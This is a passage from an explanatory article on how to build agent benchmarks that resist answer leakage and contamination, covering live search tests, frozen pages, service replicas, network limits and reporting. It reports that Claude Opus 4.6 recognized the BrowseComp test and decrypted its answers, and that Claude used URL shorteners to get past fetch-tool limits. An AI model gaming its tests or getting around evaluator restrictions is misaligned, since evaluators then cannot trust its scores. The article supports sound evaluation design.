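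4. **Look for shortcuts.** A third agent turns the question into a graph of the steps needed to answer it. It looks for steps that the answer doesn't depend on and for paths that skip some of the work, and tells the first agent what to change. The cycle repeats at least five times.

Six models then answered every question three times. Wang and colleagues discarded a question if all six models could answer it. They also discarded a question if more than 80% of its 18 responses gave the same wrong answer, because that answer might also be correct.

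People checked 400 of the finished questions against the collected evidence, and 87.8% passed every check. Roughly one question in eight therefore has a fault, such as a false fact or ambiguous wording, so a gap of a few points between two agents may mean little. The questions are also hard for people, who solved 22% when given two hours per question.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 46.2% on the English questions and 38.3% on the Chinese ones. Without tools it scored 9.0% and 14.0%. Most of the other models scored below 5% without tools, so the questions largely require a search.

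The scores without tools are low but not zero. DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote the questions, had the second-highest score without tools in both languages, 6.3% and 10.3%. It came out in 2025, so it can't have learned facts from 2026 in training. It must have guessed those answers or worked them out from older knowledge, and it may be unusually good at guessing the answers to questions it wrote. A score of several percent without tools therefore doesn't prove that a model has seen the test.

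The test also shows how much a score depends on the limits set by the harness. Each agent could make at most 40 tool calls. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5% on the English questions at high reasoning effort but only 16.5% at maximum effort, where it exceeded the limit on 75.5% of questions. The lower score alone would seriously understate the model's ability.

#### When the new questions become old

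Wang and colleagues plan to update the benchmark once a year. They will test the best models available at the time on every question, without tools, and remove the questions that most of the models get right. They will then move the cutoff date forward and generate new questions.

The paper's introduction promises continuous renewal at minimal cost, but building the first version took about 40,000 GPU hours (50 for each question kept), 57,000 searches and 64,000 page visits. The paper later gives the high cost and the scarcity of suitable new facts as reasons for updating only once a year.

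Public questions can lose their value as a test within a year. The team has released the data on Hugging Face, so search-time contamination could begin as soon as an agent can find the file or a copy of it, and training contamination could begin with the first model trained on either. The questions will also stop requiring a search as developers train models on ordinary text from 2026 that contains the same facts.

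Answers to the BrowseComp benchmark have leaked onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026). In some cases, Opus 4.6 recognized the test and decrypted the answers, so encrypting an answer file doesn't reliably protect it from an agent with web access.

The planned yearly check would miss many such leaks. It runs without tools, so it can't detect answers that agents find online. It also removes a question only if most models answer it correctly. If one developer trains on the released file and four others don't, the check removes nothing, and that developer's model keeps its advantage. Dropping a question once any model consistently answers it without tools would be safer, although the team would then need more replacements.

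Another option is to keep each batch of questions private, test all the models in the same week and publish the batch afterward. This largely prevents leaks between writing and testing, as long as the model providers don't train on the questions they receive. But once a batch is public, later models need a new one, so comparisons over time depend on the batches being equally hard.

A benchmark can introduce new tasks and still grade them predictably by the same rules. *GDPevo* (2026), which tests whether agents get better at business tasks with experience, calls for both deterministic graders, which apply fixed rules, and a way to replace exposed tasks.

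### Frozen collections of pages

A frozen collection doesn't change over time, and evaluators can delete copies of the test from it before any agent searches. BrowseComp-Plus does this for BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents that people have checked. Since every agent searches the same documents, evaluators can also tell whether the search tool missed the right page or the agent failed to use that page.

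The world outside the collection keeps changing, though. Suppose the pages date from March and the model's training data runs to November. If the model is asked who runs a company that appointed a new head in June, it may correctly name that person, and the grader will mark the answer wrong. Testers can avoid this by putting the date of the collection in the question.

Training contamination also remains, since BrowseComp's questions are no less public when the pages are frozen.

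### Replicas of real services

MultiVerse was designed to combine realistic tools with a controlled environment. Before describing it, Yang and colleagues compared existing benchmarks on eleven criteria, six of them about control and grading. The comparison suggests that benchmarks with real tools often depend on something outside the test.

Of the eleven other benchmarks in the main comparison, five got at least partial credit for being self-contained. Two of the five, τ³-bench and GAIA2, don't use the tools of real services. The remaining three are AppWorld, AutomationBench and HANDBOOK.md, and only AutomationBench also has a hidden test set. None of the three has a simulated user who can answer an agent's questions. (Yang and colleagues chose criteria that suit their own benchmark, so it is no surprise that MultiVerse meets all of them.)

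MultiVerse imitates 35 real services, including Gmail, Slack and the payment company Stripe. An engineering team wrote its 809 tools from the services' documentation. Each service has its own deterministic database, and every task comes with its own starting state.

The tools keep much of the complexity that an abstract version would drop. One function for editing Google Slides has 84 possible input fields, and the fields for text color are nested seven levels deep. The agent typically has about 150 tools per task, many of them irrelevant, and the median reference solution takes 17 calls. If a live service failed on 2% of calls, only 71% of 17-call runs would have no failures.

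The team kept the real input fields but renamed the services. Gmail, for example, became "gridwell_mail". A pilot study with three models on an earlier set of tasks found that renaming made no statistically significant difference to their success. This is weak evidence that the models didn't depend on the familiar names. The pilot didn't test whether they depended on having seen the fields before.

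To limit training contamination, Yang and colleagues kept 400 of the 796 tasks hidden. Only the lead author and the contractors who built the test have access to them, and none of these people can take part in training models. A nonprofit will run the public ranking. The separation matters because the lead author works at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini.

Some parts of MultiVerse are still unpredictable. Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the user, and three judgments from Gemini 3.1 Pro supplement the deterministic checks of the final database. Human reviewers found that the simulated user kept to its rules in 97 of 100 conversations. That is a good result, given that τ²-bench reports errors in 40% to 47% of conversations with the simulated user it inherited from τ-bench. The reviewers also found that the majority verdict of the three judgments was right in 92% to 100% of the audited cases, depending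 on the type of check.

The best combination of model and harness, GPT-6 Astra with OpenHands, solved 70.0% of the tasks. The annotators kept only tasks on which a randomly chosen strong model had failed, so this score does not estimate the combination's success with ordinary requests. The score also depends on the harness. On tasks where the agent had to ask the user for missing information, OpenHands raised Claude Sonnet 5's score by 10.3 points compared with a simple loop, but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.7.

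A replica of this quality is expensive. About 300 people wrote the tasks, and a team of about 60 at another company checked them. The replica will also slowly become outdated. When Gmail changes, MultiVerse's version stays the same until somebody updates it, so scores remain comparable but become a weaker measure of how well agents would use the current Gmail.

### Partial network access

A test can allow some network access and block the rest. CAISI found that agents in its tests used the internet mostly to install software packages. It now runs its coding tests fully offline. In cybersecurity tests, where agents also had good reasons to consult documentation, it allows package installation and access to approved websites.

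Even a short list of allowed sites can give an agent access to the answer. If an agent has to fix a bug in an old version of Django and can install any package, it can install a newer version and copy the fix. Testers can instead install the necessary packages in advance or provide a local collection that contains only versions released before the fix.

A benchmark of scientific work can supply the relevant literature instead of giving agents network access. *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) gives agents twelve research problems in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience to work on offline. For eight of the problems, the agents get a selected set of papers and notes, and the correct results stay on another machine, where the grader reads them after the agent has finished.

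This prevents the agent from searching for the answers and keeps them out of its workspace. But much of the data comes from public archives and past competitions, so a model may have learned from its training data which methods work, or even some of the results. That possibility matters when interpreting the scores, because on seven of the twelve problems at least one model did better on average than the reproduction of a published expert method.

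Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal tests in October 2026, according to Stan.

#### Blocking known sites and reading the logs

Blocking known sources of answers leaves most of the web open, so it suits tests of search. Evaluators can block Hugging Face, for example, and any page they know discusses the test. They can't block copies they don't know about, so they also have to read the logs.

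Claude used URL shorteners to get around limits in its page-fetching tool, according to Anthropic's October report. A filter that checks only the requested address, and not the page it leads to, could fail in the same way. Evaluators should therefore block sites at the network level, where the filter applies to every connection.

CAISI recommends that evaluators start reviewing logs with rules that flag too much, such as every web search or every successful solution that differs from the official one. They can then use the false alarms to refine those rules. If agents rarely break the test's rules, evaluators can remove the affected runs by hand. If violations are common, CAISI suggests adding a model to the scoring that automatically marks those runs as failures.

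Removing tasks whose answers the agent found online gives a different score from marking them as failures. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, 5 of them by finding the answer online. Removing those 5 tasks gives 55/95, or 57.9%, while marking them as failures gives 55%. If the agent could have solved all 5 by itself, its proper score would be 60%. Without a rerun, evaluators can't tell which figure is most accurate, so they should at least say which method they used.

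### A large offline test with a small live one

Evaluators can also combine two environments. For example, they could give an agent 1,000 booking tasks in a replica of a railway's site and, with the railway's permission, 100 on the live site. Each live task would have a counterpart in the replica with the same conditions.

The agent solves 820 of the 1,000 offline tasks. With 95% confidence, its success rate on such tasks is within about 2.4 points of 82%, which is precise enough to compare it with many other agents. It solves 62 of the 100 live tasks, with a margin of about 9.5 points. The live test is precise enough to show that an agent does much worse on the real site, but not to rank two agents that are three points apart.

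The counterparts help explain the gap. Suppose the agent solves 80 of the 100 counterparts offline. It solves 60 tasks in both environments, 20 only offline and 2 only live. Testers can read the transcripts of those 22 tasks to see whether the agent misread a page, the site blocked it or the service failed. If the agent misread pages, they can add crowded pages to the replica. If the service failed, the gap may have little to do with the agent.

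Testers need to measure the gap separately for each agent, because it varied widely among agents in *UniACE*'s comparison of live and saved pages.

The combination is also safer than a large live test, because fewer runs use a real service and people can supervise each one. The offline tasks still need to be new, because if the agent has memorized them, the gap in results between the two environments will include the effect of contamination.

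### What to report

To interpret a score from any of these environments, readers need at least the model version, the harness, the limits on steps and tool calls, the number of runs, the network setting and the dates of the test. *GDPevo* also reports the number of tokens and turns and the cost, since one agent may reach the same accuracy as another at many times the price.

Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to show how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details its tests require and how much uncertainty remains. The same should apply to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without disclosing the benchmark's tasks or how it had checked them, so outsiders can't tell whether they are sound.

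Evaluators can partly resolve this by publishing transcripts for a representative sample of tasks and keeping the rest hidden, as CAISI suggests. Old transcripts can become useful later. After people discovered that SWE-bench's repositories contained later history, they could check the published logs to see how much it had affected the leaderboard.

The remaining details depend on the claim:

| What the evaluator wants to claim | Suitable environment | What to report with the score |
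|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses tools and follows rules correctly | Invented tools, no network, new values and templates | Whether the tasks or their generator are public; which real difficulties the tools leave out |
| The agent can use the interface of a particular service | Offline replica | Date of the documentation; missing functions; how the builders tested the replica |
| The agent can find and combine evidence in documents | Frozen pages | Date and selection of the pages; score without tools |
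| The agent can find new information on the web | Live search with recent questions | Dates of the facts, the model's training cutoff and the test; score without tools; blocked sites; results of the log review |
| The agent can fix bugs without looking up the fix | Offline copy of the code without later history | How the testers removed the history; available packages; score on any cleaner subset |
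| The agent can do security research with ordinary reference material | Isolated target with a list of allowed sites | The list; the rules in the prompt; how the scoring treated violations |
| The agent works on a real service today | Small supervised live test with offline counterparts | Service failures and retries; effects on outsiders; margin of error; offline score on the same tasks |
| One agent is better than another | The same environment for both, with alternating runs if it is live | Differences in harness or settings; margin of error for the gap; any leak that could help one agent more |
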